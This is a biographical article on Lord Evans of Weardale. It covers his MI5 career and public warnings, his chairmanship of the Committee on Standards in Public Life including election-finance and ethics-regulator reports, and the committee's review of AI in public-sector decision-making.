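# Jonathan Evans, Lord Evans of Weardale: from MI5 to the Committee on Standards in Public Life

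## Who is Lord Evans, and what did he do at MI5?

Jonathan Evans, Lord Evans of Weardale (born 1958), is a former British intelligence officer who led MI5 as Director General from 2007 to 2013 and chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life from 2018 to 2023. MI5, formally the Security Service, is Britain's domestic security and counter-intelligence service. Evans has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of Parliament, since December 2014. He is a life peer, so his heirs do not inherit the title, and a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party group.

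The Committee on Standards in Public Life advised the Prime Minister on ethical standards. John Major set it up as Prime Minister in 1994, after scandals over the conduct of politicians, and the government replaced it in October 2025. It did not judge individual cases. It is best known for the Seven Principles of Public Life, also called the Nolan Principles after its first chairman: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. They apply to everyone who holds public office or delivers public services.

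### From recruit to Director General

Evans read classics at Bristol University and joined MI5 in 1980. In UK Parliament's *Lord Evans of Weardale* (2024), an interview with the Lord Speaker, he recalled answering an advertisement at the university careers service for the Ministry of Defence Independent Intelligence Branch. He didn't realise that MI5 had hired him until the second day of his training. MI5 then had no public profile and no basis in statute. It gained both during his 33 years there, and he thinks this improved the service.

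Evans began in counter-espionage, which in 1980 was mostly directed at the Soviet bloc. In 1985, according to MI5's *Jonathan Evans, Baron Evans of Weardale*, he moved to protective security policy and advised other departments on how to guard classified information. From the late 1980s he worked mainly on terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. Christopher Andrew writes in *Since the Cold War* that MI5 as a whole became primarily concerned with terrorism in the early 1990s, for the first time in its history.

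Evans spent some of those years as an agent handler, dealing with informants inside terrorist groups. He also worked on investigations, piecing together scattered intelligence to try to stop attacks. Little of this is on the public record. When the government chose him to lead MI5, Doward (2007) reported in the Observer article *MI5 chief told agents* that a former agent was about to expose his part in infiltrating the IRA, the main republican armed group. Between the Irish postings, Evans ran MI5's secretariat and spent two years at the Home Office, the interior ministry, working on the protection of VIPs.

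In 1999 he moved to international counter-terrorism. He took charge of that branch on 1 September 2001, ten days before al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, and al-Qaeda dominated the rest of his time in the service. He became Deputy Director General to Dame Eliza Manningham-Buller in 2005, succeeded her in April 2007 and retired in April 2013.

### The Director General's job

Evans told the Lord Speaker that the job had four parts. He had to run the organisation, which meant getting the strategy right, putting the right people in the key posts and securing enough money from the government. He had to be visible to staff as a leader, so he spent time visiting the different parts of the service. He handled the political side, meeting regularly with the Home Secretary and the Prime Minister and giving evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that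 oversees the agencies. He also looked after relations with foreign services, especially the European ones and Britain's "Five Eyes" partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which required a good deal of travel.

Evans says the two main challenges of his term were al-Qaeda's threat to Britain and its allies, and expanding MI5 massively while keeping up its work against that threat. He has called the government very generous with money, without giving a figure. In November 2007 he expected MI5 to have 4,000 staff by 2011, a quarter of them outside its London headquarters. It already had eight offices across Great Britain.

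On 10 October 2007 MI5 also took over the lead on national security work in Northern Ireland from the police there. In *The threat to national security* (2010), a speech to a City of London livery company, Evans said that MI5 had assumed the remaining threat was low and would keep falling. But dissident republicans, the splinter groups that reject the peace settlement, had carried out or attempted more than thirty attacks on national security targets in 2010 by mid-September, compared with just over twenty in all of 2009. He said the service had perhaps given too little weight to a century of Irish history, in which every republican turn to constitutional politics had left behind a hard-line faction.

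### The public warnings

MI5's Directors General had once been anonymous, but Evans gave speeches and had MI5 publish them, arguing that the service depended on the public's trust and tips. Press Gazette's *MI5 boss* (2007) reported the first, which he gave to the Society of Editors in Manchester. He said MI5 knew of at least 2,000 people it believed threatened national security through their support for terrorism, up from about 1,600 a year earlier, and suspected there were as many again it didn't know about. In the full text, which Press Gazette printed, he acknowledged that part of the rise came from better coverage of extremist networks. The figure therefore depended on how much MI5 could detect as well as on the level of danger, and in 2010 he declined to update it because people had been using it to judge how severe the threat was.

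In the same speech, Evans complained that the number of undeclared Russian intelligence officers in Britain had not fallen since the Cold War, and that MI5 still had to spend money and staff time countering spying by Russia, China and others when he would rather have used them against terrorism. A few weeks later he wrote to 300 banks, accountants and law firms about China. UPI's *MI5 warns of Chinese cyber spying* (2007) quoted a summary of the letter, which described electronic attacks sponsored by "Chinese state organizations" and designed to defeat good commercial IT security. He had not meant the letter to be public. Someone leaked it to The Times, and the Chinese government strongly denied the accusation, according to Virus Bulletin's *UK spooks spooked by possible Chinese hacking* (2007).

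Evans spent much of his 2010 speech explaining how MI5 decides whom to investigate. MI5 received several hundred new leads each month from the public, the police, foreign services, intercepted calls and informants. Officers ranked them by how directly they pointed to an attack or to support for one. They fully investigated the most worrying leads but might do very little about the lowest-ranked, some of which, Evans conceded, could turn out to be important. He also argued that risk could be reduced but not eliminated, and objected to what he called a "zero tolerance" view of terrorism, imported in his opinion from the American media, in which every successful attack is proof of a culpable government failure.

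He also said the threat was spreading beyond Pakistan. Around 50% of MI5's priority plots and leads were linked to al-Qaeda in Pakistan's tribal areas, down from around 75% two or three years earlier. British residents were training in Somali camps, and casework connected with Yemen had surged.

By 2012 cyber attacks had moved from the end of Evans's speeches to the middle. In *The Olympics and beyond* (2012), a lecture at the Mansion House a month before the London Games, he called the extent of the activity "astonishing" and described industrial-scale operations, with thousands of people behind both state espionage and organised crime. MI5 was investigating compromises at more than a dozen companies, which he said were a tiny proportion of those affected. One large London-listed company, which Evans did not name, estimated that an attack by a hostile state had cost it some £800 million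 in revenue, partly through stolen intellectual property and partly through a disadvantage in contract negotiations. He advised boards to treat such attacks as an ordinary matter of corporate governance and to demand the same of their suppliers.

He was less alarmist than the job might suggest. He told the same audience that people paid to think about security tend to conclude that future threats are growing more complex and frightening, but that after a long career he had decided this was rarely so. He added that some of his own warnings might come to nothing.

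### What MI5 knew about the 7 July bombers

On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. According to The Irish Times' *Bombings report exonerates MI5*, MI5 surveillance officers had watched, photographed and recorded two of them in 2004 while investigating a group that was planning a fertiliser bomb. The two were Shehzad Tanweer and Mohammad Sidique Khan, the ringleader. Their link to the group became public when its trial ended in April 2007, the month Evans took over MI5. The BBC reported that he denied the service had been complacent, and that MI5 put a rebuttal on its website. Evans had been the director in charge of international counter-terrorism in 2004, when the surveillance took place.

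The Prime Minister asked the Intelligence and Security Committee to look again. Its members went back to the original transcripts, logs and photographs and took over 14 months, according to the chairman's statement in the committee's *Could 7/7 have been prevented?* (2009). They declined to fault MI5, reasoning that nobody at the time had considered Khan and Tanweer a significant threat. But Khan had come to the attention of the police or MI5 at least nine times, The Independent reported, and officers who saw him and Tanweer with the leader of the fertiliser plot took them for small-time fraudsters.

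Evans had already given his main reply in Manchester. He said that extremist networks were loose and overlapping, so the more MI5 learned about them, the more likely it was to have some information about whoever carried out the next attack. MI5 could know of somebody without knowing all about him, and choosing to investigate one person meant not investigating another. On another occasion he made the point by saying, "We can only hit the crocodiles nearest to the boat," which Sengupta quoted in *Others in the Jihadist chain warranted sharper focus from MI5*.

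The argument explains why a service with limited staff will miss people. It does not establish that officers chose well in this case, and the inquest found a weakness in how they chose. Channel 4 News (2011) reported that Evans's chief of staff, who testified in February 2011 as Witness G, told the court that MI5 had had "no inkling" of the attack. He agreed that everyone in the service felt profound regret at not having prevented it. In May the coroner, Lady Justice Hallett, concluded that the evidence did not justify a finding that any organisation's failings had caused or contributed to the deaths.

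She did not conclude that there had been no failings. Two of her nine recommendations concerned MI5, and the UK Government's *Coroner's Inquests into the London Bombings of 7 July 2005* (2011) accepted both:

- MI5 should see whether it could show informants better photographs. In 2004 it had sent American investigators a badly cropped picture of a man under surveillance, to put before a cooperating witness. The witness never saw it, though he saw good pictures of the same man soon afterwards.
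- MI5 should see whether it could keep better records of how it assessed targets. In 2004 officers and their managers set priorities day by day and did not routinely write the decisions down.

The second is more serious, because if officers do not record why they passed over a suspect, nobody can later tell a reasonable judgement from a careless one. The Independent's *Coroner hits out over MI5 photo at 7/7 inquest* quoted Hallett's warning that poor records could let flawed decisions through with "dire consequences". The government replied that by 2011 MI5 was grading every investigation on a four-step scale, from attack planning down to the risk that a former suspect might re-engage, and that investigators had to give a reason whenever they changed a grade.

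The inquest also revealed that MI5 had given the parliamentarians some inaccurate evidence. The government said the errors were inadvertent, expressed regret and maintained that the conclusions of the 2009 review still stood. The government had an interest in that conclusion, but Hallett had reached a similar one after hearing evidence herself.

### Allegations of complicity in mistreatment

The other controversy concerned prisoners abroad. After 2001, some terrorism suspects detained by foreign governments accused MI5 of soliciting or colluding in their mistreatment. The best known was Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian-born British resident whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay until 2009. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal made the British government publish a summary of what American officials had told MI5 about his treatment.

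Evans had set out his general defence four months before that ruling, in *Defending the realm* (2009), a lecture at his old university. Most of the complainants were suing, so he would not discuss individual cases. He said flatly that MI5 did not torture people, collude in torture or ask others to torture on its behalf. He recalled that the attacks of September 2001 had killed nearly 3,000 people, 67 of them British, and that more attacks might have been imminent. MI5 had too little intelligence of its own, and the services that knew most about al-Qaeda worked in countries whose standards were very different from Britain's. He argued that refusing to deal with them would have meant losing information that could prevent an attack. MI5 had to work with them, cautiously, he said, or it would have been "derelict in our duty".

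The Intelligence and Security Committee found in 2005, and again in 2007, that MI5 and others had been slow to detect the emerging pattern in how the United States was treating detainees. Evans did not dispute this, but he said that officers had to act on what they knew at the time, and that MI5 made the necessary improvements once it recognised the pattern.

His defence depends on the distinction between using another service's intelligence and encouraging the methods used to obtain it. He acknowledged that interrogations of detainees by other countries, including the United States, had uncovered real plots, and said that this intelligence had saved British lives. A critic can accept this and still ask what MI5 officers knew when they continued to cooperate. A lecture could not settle that question, and Evans left the merits of each case to the courts.

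Evans said in 2012 that judges in civil cases could consider evidence only in open court, so in practice secret material could not be used and MI5 could not fully account for its actions. He supported a bill that would let judges hear such evidence in closed session. He argued that this would put more material before the courts and let foreign partners again trust Britain with their secrets, after recent cases had put that trust in doubt. The drawback is that a claimant may lose because of evidence he never sees.

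### Ethical doubts as a duty

In the Bristol lecture, Evans named two principles behind MI5's approach to ethics, "diligent judgement" and "due accountability". Diligent judgement depended on the staff, and he said the service encouraged them to debate ethical questions among themselves. Due accountability referred to outside checks by the Home Secretary, retired judges, the parliamentarians, a complaints tribunal and the auditors. The Home Secretary personally signed warrants for intrusive methods such as telephone interception, and the retired judges reviewed the use of those powers.

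He explained how this worked nine years later, at the hearing on his appointment to the standards committee. Managers told younger staff, who had not yet absorbed MI5's habits, that they had a responsibility to speak up if something seemed ethically doubtful and not "just swallow it", according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The only description of the practice is his own, and he did not say how often anyone spoke up or what happened when they did. He reasoned that the Director General, who sat in an office far from the operations and whose field experience was years out of date, was unlikely to notice an ethical problem there. The people doing the work had a better chance, provided they thought that raising it was part of their job.

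## How did he come to chair the standards committee, and how did his term go?

Evans left MI5 in April 2013 because he had "run out of room" there, as he told Markson (2024) in an interview for Civil Service World. He wanted several jobs instead of one. Later that year he joined the board of HSBC Holdings, a bank then under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend charges while a company reforms. Evans chaired the board committee that oversaw the bank's work against money laundering, bribery and other financial crime. The bank came out of the agreement in the year before October 2018. Evans claimed a degree of success for the effort but said the executives had done most of the work. From 2014 to 2015 he also sat on the board of the National Crime Agency.

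According to KPMG, Evans joined the accountancy firm's public interest committee in March 2017 and has chaired it since October 2019. The committee looks at the quality of the firm's audits, conflicts between auditing a client and selling it other services, and the risk of the firm collapsing. Evans drew a fixed fee and had no vote on the firm's board.

### In the House of Lords

His peerage in 2014 surprised him. He had hoped to give his maiden speech on a subject other than security, to avoid being typecast, but a counter-terrorism bill came up first. On 13 January 2015, days after the murders in Paris, Evans (2015), in *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill Debate*, admitted that he had been wrong to feel cautiously optimistic about Islamist terrorism when he left MI5. At least 600 people had since gone from Britain to fight in Syria and Iraq. He supported powers to hold suspects' passports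 for a limited time and to make suspects move house. He recalled one or two people who had begun to turn away from extremism after the authorities moved them away from their old circle.

He was less sure about the part of the bill that would oblige public bodies to help prevent radicalisation, and called himself "an agnostic". He doubted that this needed a law and hadn't seen the final guidance. He also rejected the idea that a country must give up liberty to gain security. He argued that strong civil liberties make a society more resilient against extremism, while fear stops people from using the freedoms they have. His condition was that the security measures be appropriate and "rightly created", and most disputes over such bills are about whether a particular measure meets that condition.

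Evans has continued to speak mainly about security. He welcomed a later bill to modernise the official secrets laws and asked ministers to reform the Official Secrets Act 1989 as well. In his 2024 interview with the Lord Speaker, which UK Parliament published, he said that peers had improved the recent legislation on foreign interference and that it had already led to arrests.

### The hearing of October 2018

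Lord Bew, a historian, stepped down as chairman of the standards committee in August 2018. Evans was not looking for another job, but Jonathan Hellewell, a Downing Street adviser he knew slightly, emailed him the advertisement. The invitation to apply therefore came from the office he would be advising on its ethics. An interview panel then selected him. At the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Pre-Appointment Hearing* (2018), held on 9 October, the MP Ronnie Cowan pressed him on how he came to apply and told him there had been 16 applicants. Evans replied that he hadn't known the number, or whether Downing Street wanted him or merely needed "a few other bodies to discount".

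David Jones, the Conservative MP chairing the session, suggested that people might regard Evans as "one of the ultimate members of the establishment" and asked how he could criticise the system from outside. Evans answered that he had been out of government for five and a half years. At MI5 he had worked for three Labour Home Secretaries and one Conservative, and keeping the service out of party politics had been part of the job. He said he belonged to no party, and could think of nothing he wanted from the government and no way it could put pressure on him. "If Government needs to be criticised I am quite happy to criticise Government," he said. He had already conceded that he was a slightly unusual fit, since a candidate who had never done anything controversial "probably would not be somebody with my career background".

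He offered to leave the Parliamentary and Political Honours Committee. He wasn't certain there was a conflict, but thought it would look wrong for the chairman of a standards watchdog to help hand out honours to politicians. He hoped to stay on the committee for gallantry awards. He also planned to give up one or two business roles to free up time, and he left the HSBC board in 2019. He kept the KPMG post, but said he would consider standing aside if the standards committee took up anything directly related to the firm.

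Evans said he would start by meeting the committee's members and the many other bodies with a stake in its work. Among possible subjects, he wanted to give priority to how organisations make values part of daily work. He had seen at the bank that box-ticking numbs people and slows them down. He also thought the committee should consider:

- the jobs that people take after leaving public office
- malpractice in academies, the state schools that operate outside local council control
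- some "quick and dirty" reports on particular issues, alongside its large, slow ones.

Evans did not mention artificial intelligence. When Jones asked how a committee without powers would get its recommendations adopted, Evans said it would have to rely on good research and publicity, and go back to challenge ministers who had not acted.

The Prime Minister, Theresa May, confirmed him as chair on 25 October for a single five-year term. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister appoints new committee chairs*, he would sit with four other independent members and three recommended by the main party leaders.

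### Election finance

Evans told Markson that he had expected the job to be like chairing a select committee, gathering evidence and issuing reports. At first it was, and the committee finished a review of local government standards in 2019 that it had begun before he arrived, then reported on AI in 2020. But from 2020 until late 2022 standards were constantly in the news, and Evans spent much of his time giving interviews. He took a card listing the seven principles to them because he found the principles surprisingly hard to remember.

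In July 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life published *Regulating Election Finance*. Evans wrote in the foreword that digital campaigning had made it harder to track who was spending money on campaigns, how much, where and on what. The committee made 47 recommendations. It wanted parties to establish the true source of donations, and companies to give no more than the after-tax profits they had made in Britain over the previous two years. Social media platforms would have to publish who paid for each election advert, how much they paid and whom it reached. The Electoral Commission, which regulates party funding, could fine a campaign at most £20,000 per offence. The committee proposed raising the maximum to £500,000 or 4% of the campaign's spending, whichever was higher. It also wanted to decriminalise administrative lapses such as filing a return late. It did not propose a cap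 on donations, and Evans had to defend the omission at the launch.

The UK Government replied in mid-September in its *Government response to 'Regulating Election Finance'* (2021). The minister, Chloe Smith, called the existing law strong and the donation rules proportionate, and promised to study most of the proposals later. On fines, she objected that parties consist mainly of volunteers and should not be treated like global companies. Evans was still asking for news in May 2023, in the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Letter from Lord Evans to Rt Hon Michael Gove MP* (2023).

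Evans later said that the government had taken up none of these recommendations. That is slightly too harsh, because the Elections Bill then before Parliament required new parties to declare assets above £500, much as the committee had proposed, and restricted foreign spending on campaigns. But Smith traced the bill's priorities to the Conservatives' 2019 manifesto, so the overlap is poor evidence of the committee's influence. A government strategy published after Evans left is better evidence, because it took up many of the 2021 proposals, including tighter checks on where donations really come from. His successor welcomed the strategy in the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *CSPL Chair responds to publication of government strategy for electoral reform*.

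### Putting the ethics bodies into law

The other large report of that year, the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Upholding Standards in Public Life* (2021), dealt with central government. Its main subject was three regulators:

- the Independent Adviser on Ministers' Interests, who investigates alleged breaches of the Ministerial Code, the Prime Minister's rules of conduct for ministers
- the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers and senior officials on the jobs they might take
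- the Commissioner for Public Appointments, who checks that ministers fill public posts fairly.

None of the three regulators had a basis in an Act of Parliament. Evans pointed out that in most such cases the government appointed the regulator, wrote the code, could dismiss the regulator or change its powers, and often decided whether anyone saw the findings. The arrangement worked only if those in power behaved well. The committee wanted Parliament to put the regulators and their codes into primary legislation. The adviser would be able to open investigations without the Prime Minister's permission and rule on whether a minister had broken the code. ACOBA's rulings would be binding, and it would be able to ban people from lobbying for up to five years.

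Evans defended the use of statute from his experience as head of MI5, a post defined in law. He told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that this gave him a firm position if ministers wanted one thing and his legal duties required another (*Propriety of governance in light of Greensill*, 2022). Sir Peter Riddell, a former Commissioner for Public Appointments, had told the committee that lacking a statutory basis left him somewhat weaker.

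He opposed merging the regulators into one ethics commission. Ministers, MPs and civil servants hold different constitutional positions and would still need separate rules, so he could not see what a merger would gain. It would also have one unelected official hold the Prime Minister and Parliament to account, and it was unclear who that official would answer to. He acknowledged that the existing system was complex and hard to understand, and that nobody had shown his committee a detailed plan for a single body.

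The committee rewrote its description of leadership, the one change it could make by itself, after evidence emerged of bullying and sexual harassment in Parliament. The new description required holders of public office to treat others with respect.

### The Paterson affair and Partygate

Evans's committee published its report on 1 November 2021. Two days later the House of Commons voted on whether to suspend Owen Paterson, a Conservative MP, as its own standards committee had recommended. After a two-year investigation, that committee and the Commons' independent standards commissioner had concluded that he had broken the ban on paid advocacy, which means lobbying for someone who is paying you. Boris Johnson's government backed an amendment that blocked the suspension and proposed that a new committee, with a Conservative chairman and a Conservative majority, review the whole system. MPs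 passed the amendment after one short debate.

Evans was due to speak about his report the next morning at the Institute for Government, a think tank, and he began with the vote. In *Upholding Standards in Public Life*, he called it "a very serious and damaging moment for Parliament". He objected to changing the rules to postpone or prevent a penalty, attacking the commissioner's integrity, and letting one party control the review. "The political system in this country does not belong to one party," he said. The government gave way the same day, according to *Five steps to higher standards in public life*, and Paterson resigned. Markson attributes the reversal to criticism from the media and MPs of all parties. There is no evidence that Evans's speech was decisive, but in giving it he did what he had told MPs in 2018 he would do.

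Evans appeared before MPs on 11 January 2022, while an inquiry was under way into Partygate, the press's name for the parties held in Downing Street and other government offices during the coronavirus lockdowns. He said the government had shown "at least a carelessness" about standards, and perhaps something worse. His examples were the parties, the Paterson vote, the handling of an inquiry into the redecoration of Downing Street, and the affair of Greensill Capital, a finance firm with close links to government.

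The Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, had withdrawn from leading the inquiry, and Sue Gray, a senior official who reported to him, had taken over. Evans said he had no doubt that she would follow the facts. Speaking for himself rather than his committee, he added that bringing in outside lawyers, as companies do, might help. Cowan asked whether an army officer or a health service manager who behaved like the Prime Minister would have lost their job. Evans declined to discuss individual cases and did not call for anybody to resign. He said that an employer can dismiss an employee, but politicians get their positions from the voters, and his committee had found no sensible way to let an appointed body remove ministers.

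### What governments accepted

The government's full answer to the November 2021 report took until July 2023, when Rishi Sunak was Prime Minister. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Upholding Standards in Public Life, November 2021* (2023) sets each recommendation beside the reply. These are some of the most important:

| What the committee proposed | What the government answered |
|---|---|
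| Put the three regulators into primary legislation | No |
| Let the Independent Adviser open investigations | In part: the Prime Minister can still refuse, but the adviser can have the reasons made public |
| Let the adviser rule on breaches of the Ministerial Code | No: the Prime Minister must decide |
| Make the rules on later jobs legally enforceable | Yes, through civil servants' contracts and a "ministerial deed" |
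| Allow lobbying bans of up to five years | No: too broad |
| Regulate the appointment of departments' non-executive directors | Yes |
| Publish special advisers' meetings with outside organisations | No |

Civil Service World's *Civil service terms and conditions to change in lobbying crackdown* reported that the government fully accepted 14 of the 34 recommendations and rejected 10 outright. Ministers argued that establishing the regulators in legislation might draw the courts into political matters. The risk is real, since people can ask judges to review how a body uses its statutory powers. But as Evans had pointed out to MPs, the First Civil Service Commissioner already had a statutory basis. Some of the refusals were reasonable. The Institute for Government thought that barring people from any work related to their old policy area would probably have gone too far.

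In the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Reforming standards in central government* (2023), Evans welcomed the enforceable job rules and the greater openness, and regretted the decisions on legislation and on the adviser's powers. He told the Lord Speaker a year later that governments had mostly turned the committee's recommendations down, though Sunak's had adopted some. For the 2021 report, this fits what governments did but is too gloomy about their written replies. Transparency International UK (2025), an anti-corruption group, counted six of the 34 recommendations as implemented under the Conservatives and two more under Labour by October 2025. Evans had also told MPs in January 2022, before Sunak took office, that Johnson's government had accepted a change the committee had sought, under which a minister need not resign over a small breach of the code.

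Evans does not think the committee should have been able to insist. "We don't have any power but we do have an influential voice," he told Markson. He told the Lord Speaker that elected leaders must have the final say, because their authority comes from the voters, and that the Prime Minister cannot be taken out of the process. His plan for the Ministerial Code followed the same reasoning. The adviser would establish the facts and publish them, and the Prime Minister would then decide what to do about the minister. The government objected that deciding whether a minister has broken the code is also part of the Prime Minister's job. Under either scheme, a Prime Minister who ignores a finding answers only to Parliament and the electorate. Evans accepts this, and calls the voters' willingness to take standards into account the most important safeguard.

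He had more control over the committee's agenda. Its last major report under him, *Leading in Practice* (January 2023), covered leadership and everyday values, interests he had described at his hearing.

### After Evans

Evans's term ended on 31 October 2023. Doug Chalmers, a retired army lieutenant general, took over on 12 December, and MPs criticised ministers for "once again" leaving a gap between chairs (Dunton, 2023, *MPs back Doug Chalmers as new Committee on Standards in Public Life chair*).

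On 13 October 2025 the Labour government replaced the committee with the Ethics and Integrity Commission, again under Chalmers. According to a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025), the commission has extra duties to report each year to the Prime Minister on the health of the standards system and to help public bodies write codes of conduct. It is not a regulator and cannot investigate individual cases, so it is much weaker than the powerful single body that Evans had argued against. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, in *Informing the establishment of a new ethics watchdog* (2026), still found the change ironic, because it had unsuccessfully pressed his committee for an independent ethics commission in January 2021.

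*Experts voice fears as Ethics and Integrity Commission goes live* (Dunton, 2025) reported complaints from anti-corruption organisations that the new commission was not fully independent and had no statutory basis. The same reorganisation abolished ACOBA. Evans had warned the Lord Speaker in 2024 that a government could "just get rid of" ethics bodies that were not set up in statute.

Evans now chairs the HALO Trust, a charity that clears landmines and helps communities recover from war. In January 2024 he joined the international advisory council of the Institute of Business Ethics.

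## How did the committee come to take up artificial intelligence?

On 25 March 2019, five months after the Prime Minister confirmed Evans as chair, his committee announced a review of artificial intelligence (AI) and standards in the public sector.

### From "planned work" to a review

The Committee on Standards in Public Life discussed artificial intelligence on 10 January 2019, at its first meeting of the year. Its *Two Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that members considered how best to explore "planned work" on the use and effects of AI in public services. They also wanted to know how officials could uphold standards when commissioning and deploying AI, and whether it needed safeguards or regulation.

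The word "planned" suggests that somebody had raised the subject earlier, as does the phrase "next steps on AI and the Principles" in the committee's *Two Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting Agenda* (2019). Evans had been chair for eleven weeks at the time. Neither document names who proposed the review or shows whether the idea predated his appointment, so they give no grounds for crediting it to Evans or anyone else.

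The agenda listed AI under the same item as a discussion paper on the Seven Principles by Professor Mark Philp, who chaired the Research Advisory Board, the committee's group of academic advisers. Members debated whether some of the principles needed restating, and asked their staff to spend the next few months looking for evidence on values such as respect and compassion. AI therefore gave the committee another reason to consider whether a list from 1995 still covered what the public expected of officials, which it was already doing.

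On 28 February the committee set aside an hour for AI, more than for any other item on its *Two Hundred and Sixty-Fourth Meeting Agenda* (2019). The *Two Hundred and Sixty-Fourth Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that members considered scoping papers, approved the project plans and agreed the terms of reference subject to amendments, which the minutes do not describe. They also dropped another idea from January, a large study of public trust, because of its prohibitive cost and likely outcome.

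Evans wrote to Theresa May on 21 March, the date set for the committee's next meeting. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Correspondence with the Prime Minister on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that he was informing her of the review and that she replied. Research Professional News' *Review to probe use of AI in the public sector* (2019) quoted his letter after the committee published it on 30 April. He wrote that the committee would examine how far the public sector already used AI, how its spread might affect standards, and what safeguards public bodies applied when they bought and deployed it.

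The Committee on Standards in Public Life announced the review four days after the letter, in a press release titled *AI and Public Standards*. In it, Evans said that data-driven technology could bring "huge advantages" in the pace and scale of services, but he also saw "major ethical and practical challenges" for accountability, objectivity and the other principles. The committee was in its 25th year, and he presented the review as a way of looking ahead. The committee expected to report in the New Year.

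### Why AI counted as a question of standards

The committee dealt with conduct in public life and had no general brief to study technology. Its case for taking up AI began with the Seven Principles, which also apply to private firms that deliver public services. Public bodies were starting to use software for part of their decision-making. If the principles govern how an official decides whom to inspect or where to send the police, everyone involved should still follow them when a program does some of that work.

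In a blog post for the Committee on Standards in Public Life on 28 March, *Why CSPL are reviewing artificial intelligence in the public sector*, Evans wrote that the principles set out how to deliver public services "regardless of whoever - or whatever - is delivering them".

"Whatever" goes further than the argument needs. A program cannot be selfless or honest in the sense meant in the principles, and it cannot answer to the public for what it does. The committee was more careful in the explanatory notes to its terms of reference, where it asked whether public office holders would still be able to uphold standards as they relied more on such technology. On this version, people keep the duties, but software may make them harder to perform. For example, an official must decide without bias but may not know that the data behind a program's recommendation are skewed. She must also account for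 the decision but may not know how the program arrived at its advice.

The committee's 2020 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, noted that public bodies would often rely on companies to develop and deliver AI, and argued that commercial involvement calls for extra care over standards. Before Evans arrived, the committee had examined private providers of public services in 2014 and 2018, and had concluded that the public is right to expect ethical conduct whoever provides the service.

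Early evidence to the review suggested that public bodies were asking little of their suppliers. In June 2019 Evans told MLex that few of the companies the committee had spoken to recalled discussing standards with government (*UK's AI ethics review puts public procurement in the spotlight*, 2019). Some said they could probably make their systems' results easier to explain, but nobody had asked them to. Suppliers have an interest in blaming their customers, but Sabine Gerdon, an official at the government's Office for AI, had told a committee hearing in May that ethical considerations were not part of the mandatory process for assessing bids.

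Simon McDougall, a senior official at the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, put more of the responsibility on the companies. He told the same hearing that when a vendor calls its system a "black box" whose workings nobody can explain, the cause is often lazy thinking and poor design.

### Choosing which schools to inspect

The report's introduction contrasts smart traffic lights, which it describes as uncontroversial, with a tool for finding weak schools. The tool used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. In 2017 it searched publicly available data for signs that a school was likely to be inadequate or failing. It found some strong correlations, and Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, began using machine learning to target its inspections. Teachers protested that the tool was unfair, lacked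 transparency and could worsen biases already present in the education system.

These complaints concern objectivity and openness, and they arose even though the software only helped Ofsted decide where to send its inspectors and did not grade any schools.

The bias could grow over time. Suppose inspectors had judged schools in poor areas more harshly than similar schools elsewhere. A model trained on their judgments would associate poverty with failure and send inspectors back to the same areas. Inspectors would find more failings there because they visited more often, and the next version of the model would be trained on those findings too. Meanwhile, a weak school in a prosperous town might go years without a visit.

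The report does not claim that this happened. Its short account explains what the teachers feared but not whether they were right, as it gives no figures for the tool's accuracy and cites no source for the protests. Ofsted also cannot inspect every school at once, so it has to choose among them, and inspectors who rely on their own judgement may be biased too. Evans similarly told MLex that it may be easier to identify the biases in a machine than in human beings, "who are quite difficult to deconstruct".

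Other parts of government were using AI for comparable work. MLex reported that British authorities were using it to find patterns in prison reports, sift visa applications and choose which vehicle-testing garages to inspect. A person may still make the final decision, but the software affects which cases get their attention.

### What the review covered

The terms of reference, which the Committee on Standards in Public Life published under the same title as the press release, gave the review four tasks:

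- to judge whether existing rules and regulations were enough to uphold standards as public bodies adopted more of this technology
- to examine how public bodies and their suppliers could build standards into systems when developing, buying and deploying them
- to consider whether AI changed how people should understand or word the Seven Principles
- to recommend guidance and, where necessary, changes in regulation.

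The review would concentrate on public services, including policing, justice and health. It would cover private companies only where they were developing AI for the public sector.

The third task left open the possibility of rewriting the principles, the committee's best-known work. Evans told MLex that they were "not holy writ" and might need revision if AI led to a radically different way of operating. He said they were a way of expressing what the public could reasonably expect from people who use its money and power, and that a different way of delivering services might call for different wording. In the end, the committee made no changes to them on account of AI.

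The committee excluded wider ethical questions about AI, such as morality and the legal personality of AI systems. Legal personality is the status that lets a company own property or be a party to a lawsuit, and some people have asked whether an AI system could have it too. Leaving that question out was sensible for a body concerned with public officials, who should not be able to pass their responsibility to a machine. The report later excluded general privacy concerns as well.

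The exclusion of morality is harder to apply, because the line between moral questions and questions of public standards is not obvious. The committee wanted to consider whether AI was appropriate in certain kinds of decision, where its use might not be in the public interest. Whether software should help decide if a prisoner goes free, for instance, is partly a moral question, but the committee could discuss it only as a matter of public standards.

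Other bodies were already working on the wider subject, including the Information Commissioner's Office, the Alan Turing Institute (a research centre with state support) and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (a government advisory body). Evans said his committee would check whether "the various pieces of this jigsaw" made a sensible picture. The committee was also studying policies in Singapore, Canada and the European Union.

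### A loose definition of AI

The committee's notes acknowledge that AI is difficult to define. They describe it as advanced autonomous systems that can solve problems normally requiring human intelligence and do not follow a set pattern in which "a given input will always equal a given output".

Read literally, this definition excludes Ofsted's tool, the example that the committee used to introduce its report. A trained model's internal settings normally stay fixed, so Ofsted would expect the same figures for the same school to produce the same result each time. The result would change if somebody retrained the model on newer data or if the design included an element of chance, but a tool for ranking schools has little need of chance. The tool was also not clearly autonomous, since it only informed Ofsted's choices.

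The review covers the tool because the committee also included "associated advanced technologies", arguing that a narrow definition might leave out systems that themselves raise concerns about standards.

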